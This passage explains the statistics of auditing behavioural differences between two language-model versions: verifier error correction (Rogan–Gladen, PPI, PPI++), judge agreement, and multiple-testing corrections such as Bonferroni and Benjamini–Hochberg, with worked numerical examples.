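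recall = answers in the cluster that fit the title ÷ all answers in the cluster.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 new answers fall into the cluster. The table compares three possible titles, with invented figures.

| Title | Answers that fit | Of these, in the cluster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user advice | 400 | 78 | 20% | 98% |
| Urges the user to see a professional | 100 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
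| Urges the user to see a cardiologist | 10 | 10 | 100% | 13% |

The first title fits nearly everything in the cluster but also much outside it, and the third is accurate but leaves out most of the cluster. The second is the best description, though a quarter of the cluster doesn't fit it.

Precision also depends on how the company samples the answers. The middle title fits 75% of answers inside the cluster and about 4% of those outside. If the company tested equal numbers from inside and outside, precision would rise from 60% to about 95% with no change in the title. The company should measure precision on a sample in which the cluster has its natural share, or reweight the result to match that share.

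A title can accurately identify which new answers belong to a cluster even if that cluster is an arbitrary slice of a continuous range. For example, "Longer answers" would have high precision and recall for the longer half of any set of answers. That would justify using the title to find longer answers, but it would not justify claiming that model B has two distinct styles of answering.

### The cost in power

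Once the describer reads a pair, the company can't use it for testing. If B really is more hedged than A in 55% of pairs, with no ties, a test on 500 held-out pairs has about 72% power at a threshold of 0.05. A test on all 1,000 pairs would have about 94% power, but only for a hypothesis that somebody had written before seeing any of them.

Reserving more than half the data for testing is often better than splitting it evenly. Pope and colleagues' describer typically read only 20 pairs for each hypothesis. If the company gave its describer 200 pairs and kept 800 for testing, power would rise to about 88%. Egami and colleagues used 10% of a large collection of consumer complaints for discovery and 90% for testing. However, a describer that reads less may overlook rare behaviors, and held-out data can't validate a hypothesis that was never proposed. Egami and colleagues point out that the right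 balance is hard to know in advance, because the size of the test should depend on the hypothesis, which hasn't been written when the data is split.

For language models, the dilemma is often avoidable. Social scientists must recruit more people to enlarge an experiment, but a company can usually run more prompts through A and B. Verification is also cheap. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents to generate and validate each hypothesis. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the outputs come from a limited record, such as users' complaints about one faulty release. An auditor with 60 conversations from such a record might do better to write a few hypotheses before reading any of them, then test the hypotheses on all 60.

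## Errors made by the verifier

Testing on held-out outputs does not correct for a verifier that wrongly labels long outputs as cautious. The effect of such errors depends on how often the verifier makes them and whether its error rate is the same for both versions.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Suppose the hypothesis is "B discourages users from seeing a doctor more often than A does". The true rate for each version is the share of its answers in which careful human readers would find this behavior. The verifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A specificity of 95% means a false positive rate of 5%.

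Each flagged answer is either a true case that the verifier caught or a non-case that it flagged by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The table applies this to a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 4% |
| True cases flagged, as a share of all answers | 1.8% | 3.6% |
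| Non-cases flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Observed rate | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Share of flagged answers that are true cases | 27% | 43% |

The verifier is right about 95% of A's answers, but only 27% of the answers it flags are true cases. A has 49 non-cases for every true case, so even a low error rate on the non-cases produces more false flags than correct ones.

The problem gets worse as the behavior gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Missed violations affect the estimate less, because missing a tenth of them lowers the measured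 rate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false positives down, as long as the model still catches enough of the violations.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For A, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, and for B it is (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.04. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the verifier does better than chance. If the verifier guesses at random, its sensitivity and specificity add to 1, and the formula divides by zero.

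### Equal errors hide differences

If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, then

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a random one. Here it is 0.85, so a true difference of 2 points becomes an observed difference of 1.7. The errors distort the ratio more, since B's true rate is double A's but its observed rate is only a quarter higher.

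The test loses more power than one might expect from a J of 0.85, because the false positives also add noise. With 1,000 answers from each version and a significance threshold of 0.05, the test would have about 84% power to detect this difference if the verifier were perfect. With the imperfect verifier, it has about 42%, and the company would need roughly 3,300 answers from each version to reach 84% power.

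Equal error rates don't create false discoveries, however. If the true rates are equal, the observed rates are equal too, and the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis no more often than it should. In pairwise comparisons, a verifier that errs in B's favor as often as in A's pulls the results toward an even split, which makes a real difference harder to find but can't produce a false one.

### Unequal errors create differences

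Now suppose that the true rate is 2% in both versions and that the sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but that the false positive rate is 5% on A's answers and 8% on B's. The observed rates are

A: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%,

B: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 9.6%.

The gap is about 2.9 points, although the versions do not differ in the behavior the hypothesis describes. With 5,000 outputs from each version, the standard error of the gap is about 0.55 points. The gap is therefore about 5.4 standard errors above zero, and the one-sided p-value is about 4 in 100 million. This is well below 0.00025, the threshold under a very strict correction for 200 hypotheses (0.05 divided by 200).

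More data makes the error look more convincing. The same gap would be only 1.7 standard errors above zero with 500 outputs from each version, but nearly 11 with 20,000.

When the true rates are equal,

observed gap = true rate × difference in sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × difference in false positive rate.

For a rare behavior, a difference in false positive rate distorts the gap far more than a difference in sensitivity. If the true rate were 2%, a three-point difference in sensitivity would move the gap by only 0.06 points, while the same difference in false positive rate would move it by 2.9. Unequal errors can also reverse a real difference. If the company had halved the behavior, from 4% in A to 2% in B, the rate measured by this verifier would rise from 8.4% to 9.6%.

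The statistical test correctly finds that the verdicts differ between the versions, but that doesn't mean the behavior differs. The answers must differ in some way, because if A and B were the same model, the verifier would make the same errors on both, on average. The company therefore can't detect the problem by comparing a model with itself.

### Where unequal errors come from

The verifier may wrongly flag longer answers more often because they contain more sentences it could misread. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of misreading any one sentence as discouraging a visit to the doctor. An answer of ten sentences then has a 5% chance of a false flag, and an answer of 17 sentences has an 8% chance. Longer answers from B would therefore be enough to produce the false gap in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists length and style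 among the factors that may influence a language model's judgments apart from the quality it is supposed to judge.

Format can have the same effect. If B puts its advice under bold headings such as "Important", a verifier may count the headings as warnings, even when A gives the same advice in an ordinary sentence.

The company can look for such effects by comparing answers of similar length from A and B. If the gap disappears at every length, length may have caused it. But this check can also hide a real difference, since B's answers may be longer because they contain more warnings. Human readers have to decide which explanation is right.

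The hypothesis itself can also bias the verifier toward finding the trait it describes. The prompt that Pope and colleagues gave their verifier presented each hypothesis as a fact, stating that it "describes the difference between two clusters of texts". A verifier told that one model is condescending may label any friendly aside as condescending. This can't favor either model directly, because the verifier isn't told which model wrote the text. But if model B writes more friendly asides, more of its text will be falsely flagged.

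A neutral question, such as "Does this answer talk down to the user?", reduces the risk. Testing the opposite claim also helps. If the verifier picks B as the more cautious version and, when asked separately, also picks B as the more reckless one, it is probably responding to something other than caution.

The company can cause unequal errors itself by changing verifiers. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on one policy. GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.3 points above it. If a company had used GPT-5.4 to label A's answers last year and Gemini to label B's this year, it could have found a six-point gap between two identical versions. The same verifier, with the same prompt, should label both sets of answers, which may mean labeling the old ones again.

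### Calibrating on human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires estimates of the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. The company can get these from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the verifier have labeled. The people should not know which version wrote an output or what the verifier decided. If they find 100 true cases and the verifier flagged 90 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.90.

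These estimates are uncertain, and the final interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] ÷ (s₁ + s₀ − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate among the n outputs that only the verifier labeled, and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s₁ is estimated from m₁ true cases in the calibration set, and the specificity s₀ from m₀ non-cases. The three terms in the square brackets represent the uncertainty in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Dividing by the square of J magnifies all three, so a poor verifier makes the interval very wide.

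For version A, with 5,000 outputs, the usual 95% interval around the observed rate is 6.7% plus or minus 0.7 points, which is narrow but far from the true rate of 2%. With a calibration set of 100 cases and 100 non-cases, the corrected estimate is 2% plus or minus 5 points. About 97% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because 100 non-cases are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 2% or 10%. Raising the number of non-cases to 2,000 narrows the margin to about 1.4 points.

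Dobi and colleagues draw the same conclusion at Pinterest, where they set the number of human checks based on how many non-violations they need. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between cases and non-cases, which in this example gives about ten non-cases for every case.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, on a simulated verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates, using 1,000 outputs and 200 human labels each time. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled.

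A company already paying for human labels might do better to estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the verifier's corrected verdicts are more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with an unlimited supply of outputs for the verifier to label. At 95%, the corrected verdicts are better only for true rates between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven language models they examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

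Human labels contain errors too. In Pinterest's data, a majority vote of three reviewers matched the experts' final labels better than a single reviewer did. Lee and colleagues' method treats the human label as the truth, so the correction won't remove any bias the human labelers share with the verifier.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues published another way of combining a few human labels with many model labels in 2023, under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. Instead, it measures how far the verifier's rate is from the human rate on a random sample of the outputs, and subtracts that difference:

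estimate = verifier's rate on the unlabeled outputs − (verifier's rate − human rate on the labeled outputs).

Suppose the verifier flags 6.7% of 5,000 answers. On another 500 answers, chosen at random, it flags 34 (6.8%), while people find 10 true cases (2.0%). The estimated true rate is then 6.7% − (6.8% − 2.0%) = 1.9%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the verifier less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

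estimate = human rate + λ × (verifier's rate on the unlabeled outputs − verifier's rate on the labeled outputs).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the verifier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the λ that minimizes the variance. In this example that λ is about 0.24, so the estimate is 2.0 + 0.24 × (6.7 − 6.8), or just under 2.0%. With 500 human labels and 5,000 further verdicts, the paper's variance formulas give the following standard errors.

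| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 |
| PPI | 1.05 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.23 |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ is more precise, but only by as much as 130 more human labels would have been. A verifier that most people would consider accurate adds little to an estimate of a rare behavior, because most of its flags are wrong.

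Chen and colleagues compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 act as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random 10% of the votes as human labels and hid the rest. In several cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, an interval 0.9 wide gives almost no information about it.

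Even in the best of these results, the judges' verdicts added little or nothing, because the 40 to 50 human votes in each trial would have given an interval about 0.25 wide on their own. Both judges did poorly when Claude's opponent was Qwen3-235B, with a J of about 0.14.

### Which correction suits which calibration set

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it is more precise, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when the calibration set has a different share of true cases. Which argument matters more depends on how the company chose which outputs people would label.

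Suppose it collected equal numbers of true cases and non-cases, to have enough of each. On that set the verifier flags 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5% of the outputs, which is 2.5 points below the human rate of 50%. PPI would add this difference to A's observed rate, raising it from 6.7% to 9.2%, although the true rate is 2%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many cases the set contains. PPI therefore needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs in question, or on a sample with known selection probabilities that the analysis can adjust for.

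Rogan–Gladen also requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration set as in the outputs, so calibrating the verifier once and using the result for every model can produce wrong corrections. In the earlier example of unequal errors, applying A's false positive rate of 5% to B's answers would give B a corrected rate of (0.096 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 5.5%. The correction would widen the false gap from 2.9 points to about 3.5. A worse verifier would widen the gap much more, because the error is divided by J.

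*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Fiedler compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and used other language models to judge the answers. The table gives his estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

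| Method | Math (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

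In biology, Gemma was ahead, but the uncorrected verdicts showed it well behind, and the shared correction showed it 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction showed it 21.8 points behind. Separate calibrations removed the confident error but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. Across the two judges and two calibration set sizes, three of the four PPI++ intervals in biology lay entirely above the true value.

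Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before trusting any correction. In biology, these estimates gave a clear warning, since Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In math, the warning was much weaker, because the values were 0.52 and 0.40 and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still produced a wrong answer with high confidence.

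For rare behaviors, the company should compare false positive rates as well as J. In the example with false positive rates of 5% and 8%, J is 0.85 for A and 0.82 for B, which looks like close agreement. If B's sensitivity were also three points higher, J would be identical and the false gap between the versions would remain. Detecting a difference between 5% and 8% with 80% power takes about 1,060 human-labeled non-cases from each version. No company will label that many for each of 200 hypotheses, but it might for one that would delay a release.

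### Having people read the flagged answers

For a rare behavior, it takes less work to have people read every answer that the verifier flags. In the example of unequal errors, the verifier flags 335 of A's 5,000 answers and 482 of B's. People read these 817 answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. Some unflagged answers are mixed in so that the readers don't assume every answer is a case. They would find about 90 true cases from each version, and the false gap would disappear.

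The readers would not see the true cases that the verifier missed, about ten from each version in this example. If the verifier misses more of B's cases than of A's, the comparison will still be wrong, though for rare behaviors this error is usually much smaller than the one false positives cause. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers would reveal a serious failure, such as missing most cases, but it would not measure the sensitivity precisely, because 500 unflagged answers would contain about one true case.

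This method suits the few hypotheses that have passed the statistical test and that somebody intends to act on. If the behavior is common, the verifier would flag too many answers for people to read, so it makes more sense to label a random sample from each version and apply PPI++. Dobi and colleagues apply no correction when the estimated false positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, a verifier with a 5% false positive rate would need correcting whenever it flagged fewer than about half of the outputs.

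### Agreement between verifiers

Human labels are expensive, so developers often check one language model against another. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2025), a system that describes differences in style and tone between models, has a filter of this kind. Several language models judge the same pairs of answers on each proposed trait, and the system discards traits on which the judges don't agree well enough. It measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

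kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The filter helps remove vague hypotheses, because if two capable models can't agree on which answers have "more depth", readers of the report probably won't either.

High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Suppose two judges decide which of two answers is more cautious, and each picks the longer one 90% of the time. If length has nothing to do with caution, each judge is right only half the time. Yet they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the pairs, and their kappa is 0.64, which many researchers would consider substantial. Language models trained on similar data may well share such habits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

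A filter on kappa can also discard a good hypothesis about a rare behavior. Suppose the behavior appears in 2% of answers, and two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, with independent errors. They agree on 90% of the answers, but chance alone would produce 87% agreement because both leave most answers unflagged, so their kappa is only 0.23. These judges are as accurate as the verifier in the earlier examples, and their kappa is low mostly because the behavior is rare. Low agreement is a reason for people to read the disputed answers before the company drops the hypothesis.

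A majority vote among several models can remove an error only if most of them judge that case correctly. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a majority vote of three language models matched the lowest false positive rate of any single model in the panel, and it caught more violations than either of the two models with that rate.

### How much depends on the choice of verifier

Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis with three verifiers: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Next-80B, which they used for their main results. Each verifier assessed 200 hypotheses for each of three altered models. The table shows the total numbers that passed, calculated from the paper's averages.

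| Altered model | Qwen | Gemini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another model's reasoning | 158 | 160 | 134 |
| Edited to change ten facts | 88 | 42 | 50 |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 10 | 1 | 2 |

All three verifiers ranked the alterations in the same order, from most to least noticeable. But for the model with ten edited facts, switching from Qwen to Gemini would have halved the list of findings. The verifiers also disagreed considerably about individual texts. Correlations between Qwen's scores and the other verifiers' ranged from about 0.37 to 0.63 and tended to be lowest for the Harry Potter model, where there was least to detect.

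Qwen generally separated the models best. In the paper's table, its AUCs were significantly higher than GPT-5-nano's in six of nine comparisons, although the text gives eight. Qwen may be the most accurate verifier, and the others may have missed real differences, but the experiment can't confirm this because no human labels show which hypotheses were true. A verifier that picks up more irrelevant cues, such as length, would also separate the models better and pass more hypotheses.

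In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human annotators in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published studies, then used those labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion was wrong for about one hypothesis in three with the best models, and for about half with small models. More accurate models made fewer such errors, but even highly accurate ones made some. The errors were also less common where the effects were large. Common statistical corrections helped little, because they reduced false positives but caused more real effects to be missed.

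Researchers can also get the result they want through their choice of model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that a handful of models and a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make almost anything statistically significant. Researchers can do this without meaning to. Someone at the company might see that "B is more cautious" has failed, decide that the verifier's prompt was unclear, improve it and run the test again, when nobody would have looked at the prompt if the hypothesis had passed.

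The company should therefore commit to a verifier and its prompt when it commits to the list of hypotheses. It can also name a second verifier then, run both, and publish both results whatever they are. If B is more cautious according to only one verifier, people should read the answers on which the verifiers disagree before anyone reports the finding.

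## Correcting for the number of hypotheses tested

Even with a perfect verifier, testing many hypotheses produces false discoveries. Suppose the company tests 200 hypotheses on its held-out set and reports each one with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 20 of them describe real differences and the tests have 80% power, 16 of the 20 will pass. About 5% of the other 180, or nine, will pass too. The company will report 25 findings, of which nine, or 36%, are false.

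The false share was 20% in the earlier example with 40 real differences, and it would be 100% if there were no real differences, so a threshold of 0.05 is little help in judging how far to trust the list. A correction for multiple testing sets a stricter threshold based on the batch, which is all the hypotheses tested together. Both standard corrections assume that the company fixed the batch before running any tests.

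### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of reporting even one false discovery, which statisticians call the familywise error rate. It divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses, so the company would report only those with a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025 or less.

A hypothesis that describes no real effect then has at most a 0.00025 chance of passing. The chance that at least one such hypothesis passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. This bound holds even if the hypotheses overlap.

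The stricter threshold reduces power. A test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has about 16% at 0.00025, so the company would find about three of the 20 real differences. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes finds more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 200, the next with 0.05 ÷ 199, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The gain is tiny when a batch of 200 contains few real differences.

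### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead proposed limiting the expected share of discoveries on the list that are false. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit: its rank ÷ the number of hypotheses × the target FDR.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
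4. Report that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

The table applies both corrections at 0.05 to a batch of ten hypotheses.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Both |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
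| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, the company would report seven hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg reports six and Bonferroni three.

A p-value can exceed its own limit and still pass, as long as one further down the table is within its limit. If the fifth p-value had been 0.027, above its limit of 0.025, the company would still report it because the sixth is within its limit.

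To see why the limits rise with rank, suppose the company reported every finding with a p-value of 0.028 or less. With ten hypotheses, it could expect at most 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false discoveries. It would report six findings, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.28 ÷ 6, or 4.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.041 would add one finding but increase the estimate to 0.41 ÷ 7, or 5.9%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure chooses the threshold that gives the longest list while keeping this estimate within the target.

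The same calculation can assess a fixed threshold after the fact. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues, which screened hypotheses at a p-value of 0.001, tested 60 in each direction on 675 problems. With 81,000 tests in total, chance alone would produce at most about 81 of its 3,296 discoveries, or 2.5%. The threshold was therefore strict enough for the number of tests, although the estimate doesn't account for Flan-T5's errors or the reuse of the discovery half.

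The next table applies each rule to the batch of 200 with 20 real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg figures are approximate averages for independent tests.

| Rule | p-value limit | Real differences found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 16 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% target | about 0.005 | about 9 | about 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% target | about 0.0017 | 6 or 7 | about 0.3 |
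| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00025 | about 3 | about 0.05 |

More data can restore the lost power. The company would need about twice as many held-out outputs to find 16 of the 20 again with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, and about three times as many with Bonferroni.

The advantage of Benjamini–Hochberg over Bonferroni grows with the number of real differences, because each small p-value raises the limit for the others. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, all 32 hypotheses described real effects of various sizes. Bonferroni found 42% of them and Benjamini–Hochberg found 65%. With four hypotheses, two of them real, the figures were 62% and 70%.

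Benjamini and Hochberg's proof covers independent tests, and hypotheses about the same answers are rarely independent. The guarantee also holds only on average over many batches. If a batch contains no real differences, the procedure usually yields no findings, but up to 5% of the time it yields some, and all of them are false.

### Which error to control in an audit

The Bonferroni correction is appropriate when a single false discovery could lead to the wrong decision. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one and then choosing one of those that did better. A company makes a similar choice if it tests five candidate versions of a model for sycophancy and releases one found to be significantly less sycophantic than the current version. An auditor who tests 200 hypotheses and tells a regulator that a model deceives its users, based on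 one of them, also needs this protection.

FDR control suits screening, where findings are leads for further work. If a team will test every finding on new prompts, a false one wastes a few hours, but the team may never look into a real difference that was left off the list. A target of 10% or even 20% can make sense, as long as the team can handle the number of false leads. FDR control also suits an overall judgment based on many findings, such as "B's style has changed a lot", because a few errors would not change it.

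Correcting for multiple hypotheses can cause many true findings to be missed. Madras and colleagues took methods that had relied on an agent's judgment and added FDR control, using a correction based on the e-value, another measure of evidence. With the same number of queries to the target model, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, because some of the queries now had to be used for testing.

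FDR control doesn't protect a reader who picks findings from the list. Suppose the company reports 40 findings at an FDR of 5%, so about two are false, and a journalist quotes the four most alarming. False findings can be surprising, so both could well be among those four, in which case half of what the journalist quotes is false. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (2021) describes methods that bound the share of false findings in every possible subset at once, so people can look at all the results before choosing.

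A simpler solution is to publish the Benjamini–Hochberg list and mark the findings that also pass Bonferroni. The chance that at least one marked finding is a false discovery is at most 5%, so a reader who picks any one of them has at most a 5% chance of picking a false discovery.

### What counts as the batch

Both corrections depend on the number of hypotheses, so someone has to decide which ones to count. A good rule is to count every hypothesis the company would have reported if its held-out result had been favorable.

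If the describer writes 400 hypotheses and somebody deletes 200 before anyone opens the held-out set, the batch is 200. Deleting hypotheses after seeing the results weakens the correction. If the company drops the three hypotheses in the batch of ten with p-values of 0.12, 0.45 and 0.80 as "not interesting", the limit for the seventh rises to 0.05 and all seven remaining hypotheses pass, just as they would have without a correction.

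**Several prompt sets.** Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial of two heart attack treatments with 40 comparisons in four groups. They corrected for the 15 comparisons of deaths and other clinical events as one batch. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, which was below their procedure's limit of 0.0133 but above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033. If all 40 comparisons had been one batch, it would have passed their procedure only if the other 25 had included at least four small p-values. Eleven of those 25 compared the patients at the start of the trial, when the two treatment groups should have been alike.

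*Simultaneous inference* (2008) describes the choice between pooling and separating hypotheses as a trade-off. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the false discovery rate, but the estimate may be wrong for one part of the batch. Suppose the company tests 100 hypotheses on medical prompts, of which 40 are true, and 100 on poetry prompts, of which none are. With the power assumed above, a pooled Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% finds about 18 of the 40 medical differences and has a 38% chance of reporting at least one false difference for poetry. Separate corrections find about 24 of the medical differences and cut that chance to 5%. The company should correct separately when it has reason, before testing, to expect the prompt sets to give different results.

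Correcting within each prompt set separately is unreliable if the company then discusses only the sets that produced findings. If the company corrects within each of 20 prompt sets at 5% and there are no real differences, about one set will produce findings by chance, and all of them will be false. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) shows that no procedure can guarantee a low error rate within each selected group in every case, since a selected group may contain no real differences. One remedy is to multiply the target error rate by the fraction of sets selected. If the company selects three of 20 prompt sets, it corrects within each at 3/20 of 5%, or 0.75%, which limits the average error rate over the selected sets.

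Summarizing test results can also raise the proportion that are false. Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015) studied this in genetics, where researchers test many gene variants against many traits and then list the variants linked to at least one trait. They showed that controlling the FDR over all the tests doesn't control it for that list. In the running example, suppose the company tests 200 hypotheses on each of ten prompt sets. Ten hypotheses are true and pass on every set, giving 100 true results, and five others each pass on one set by chance. Five of the 105 results, or 4.8%, are false. But if the company lists the hypotheses that passed on at least one prompt set, five of the 15 entries, or a third, are false.

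If a hypothesis counts as validated when any of three verifiers passes it, a false hypothesis has about a 14% chance of passing at the 0.05 level, assuming the verifiers' results are independent. The company can treat each of the 600 combinations of hypothesis and verifier as a separate test and correct for them as one batch. Or it can require all three verifiers to agree, by taking the largest of the three p-values for each hypothesis and correcting the resulting 200 p-values as one batch.

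Some researchers argue that a correction isn't always necessary. Rubin, in a post for *Critical Metascience*, says that adjusting for the familywise error rate is appropriate for a joint claim of the form "H1 or H2", which researchers don't always make. Lakens (2020) replies to arguments of this kind that anyone who makes a claim based on a test has to control the error rate, and that many researchers cite such arguments because they are convenient. Rubin's point applies if the company asked one question in advance, such as whether B gives worse medical advice, and would report the answer either way. It doesn't apply to a describer's 200 hypotheses, because the company reports whichever pass.

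If the company runs the describer twice and tests both sets of hypotheses on the same held-out answers, it has to correct for all 400 hypotheses together. If it repeats the whole procedure on fresh prompts, it can correct each run separately, but it has to report every run. When there are no real differences, five runs at a 5% target have up to a 23% chance of producing at least one false finding, and a company that published only its "best" run would publish the run with the false finding.

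### A system that corrects its hypotheses

Pope and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the results of their blinded tests on held-out answers. They took prompts from three collections.

- Persona has 135 categories of statements about values and personality, and the model says whether it would make each statement. Each category served as a cluster.
- BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. A program grouped them into 50 clusters.
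- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which the program grouped into 15 clusters.

The describer, GPT-5, wrote one hypothesis for each cluster, which gave 135, 50 and 15 hypotheses for the three collections. For each hypothesis, the verifier scored equal numbers of answers from each model, and the researchers computed a p-value from the scores with a one-sided Mann–Whitney test. They then corrected the p-values within each collection at the 5% level.

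The AUC that a hypothesis needs in order to pass depends on how many answers the verifier scores. If the scores carry no information about which model wrote an answer, then

standard error of the AUC ≈ 1 ÷ √(3N),

where N is the total number of scored answers. With 400 answers, the standard error is about 0.029. A hypothesis tested alone would need an AUC of about 0.55 to reach a p-value of 0.05. As the only discovery in a batch of 135, it would need about 0.60.

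The required AUC falls when other hypotheses in the batch do well. In the study of the Harry Potter model, a hypothesis with an AUC of 0.572 passed on BOLD, while one with an AUC of 0.567 failed on Persona. The formula above gives p-values of about 0.006 and 0.010 respectively. A hypothesis with a p-value of 0.006 can pass on BOLD only if at least seven hypotheses have p-values of 0.007 or less, and about ten hypotheses passed. The hypothesis on Persona would have passed only if about 27 others had been similarly strong, and none were.

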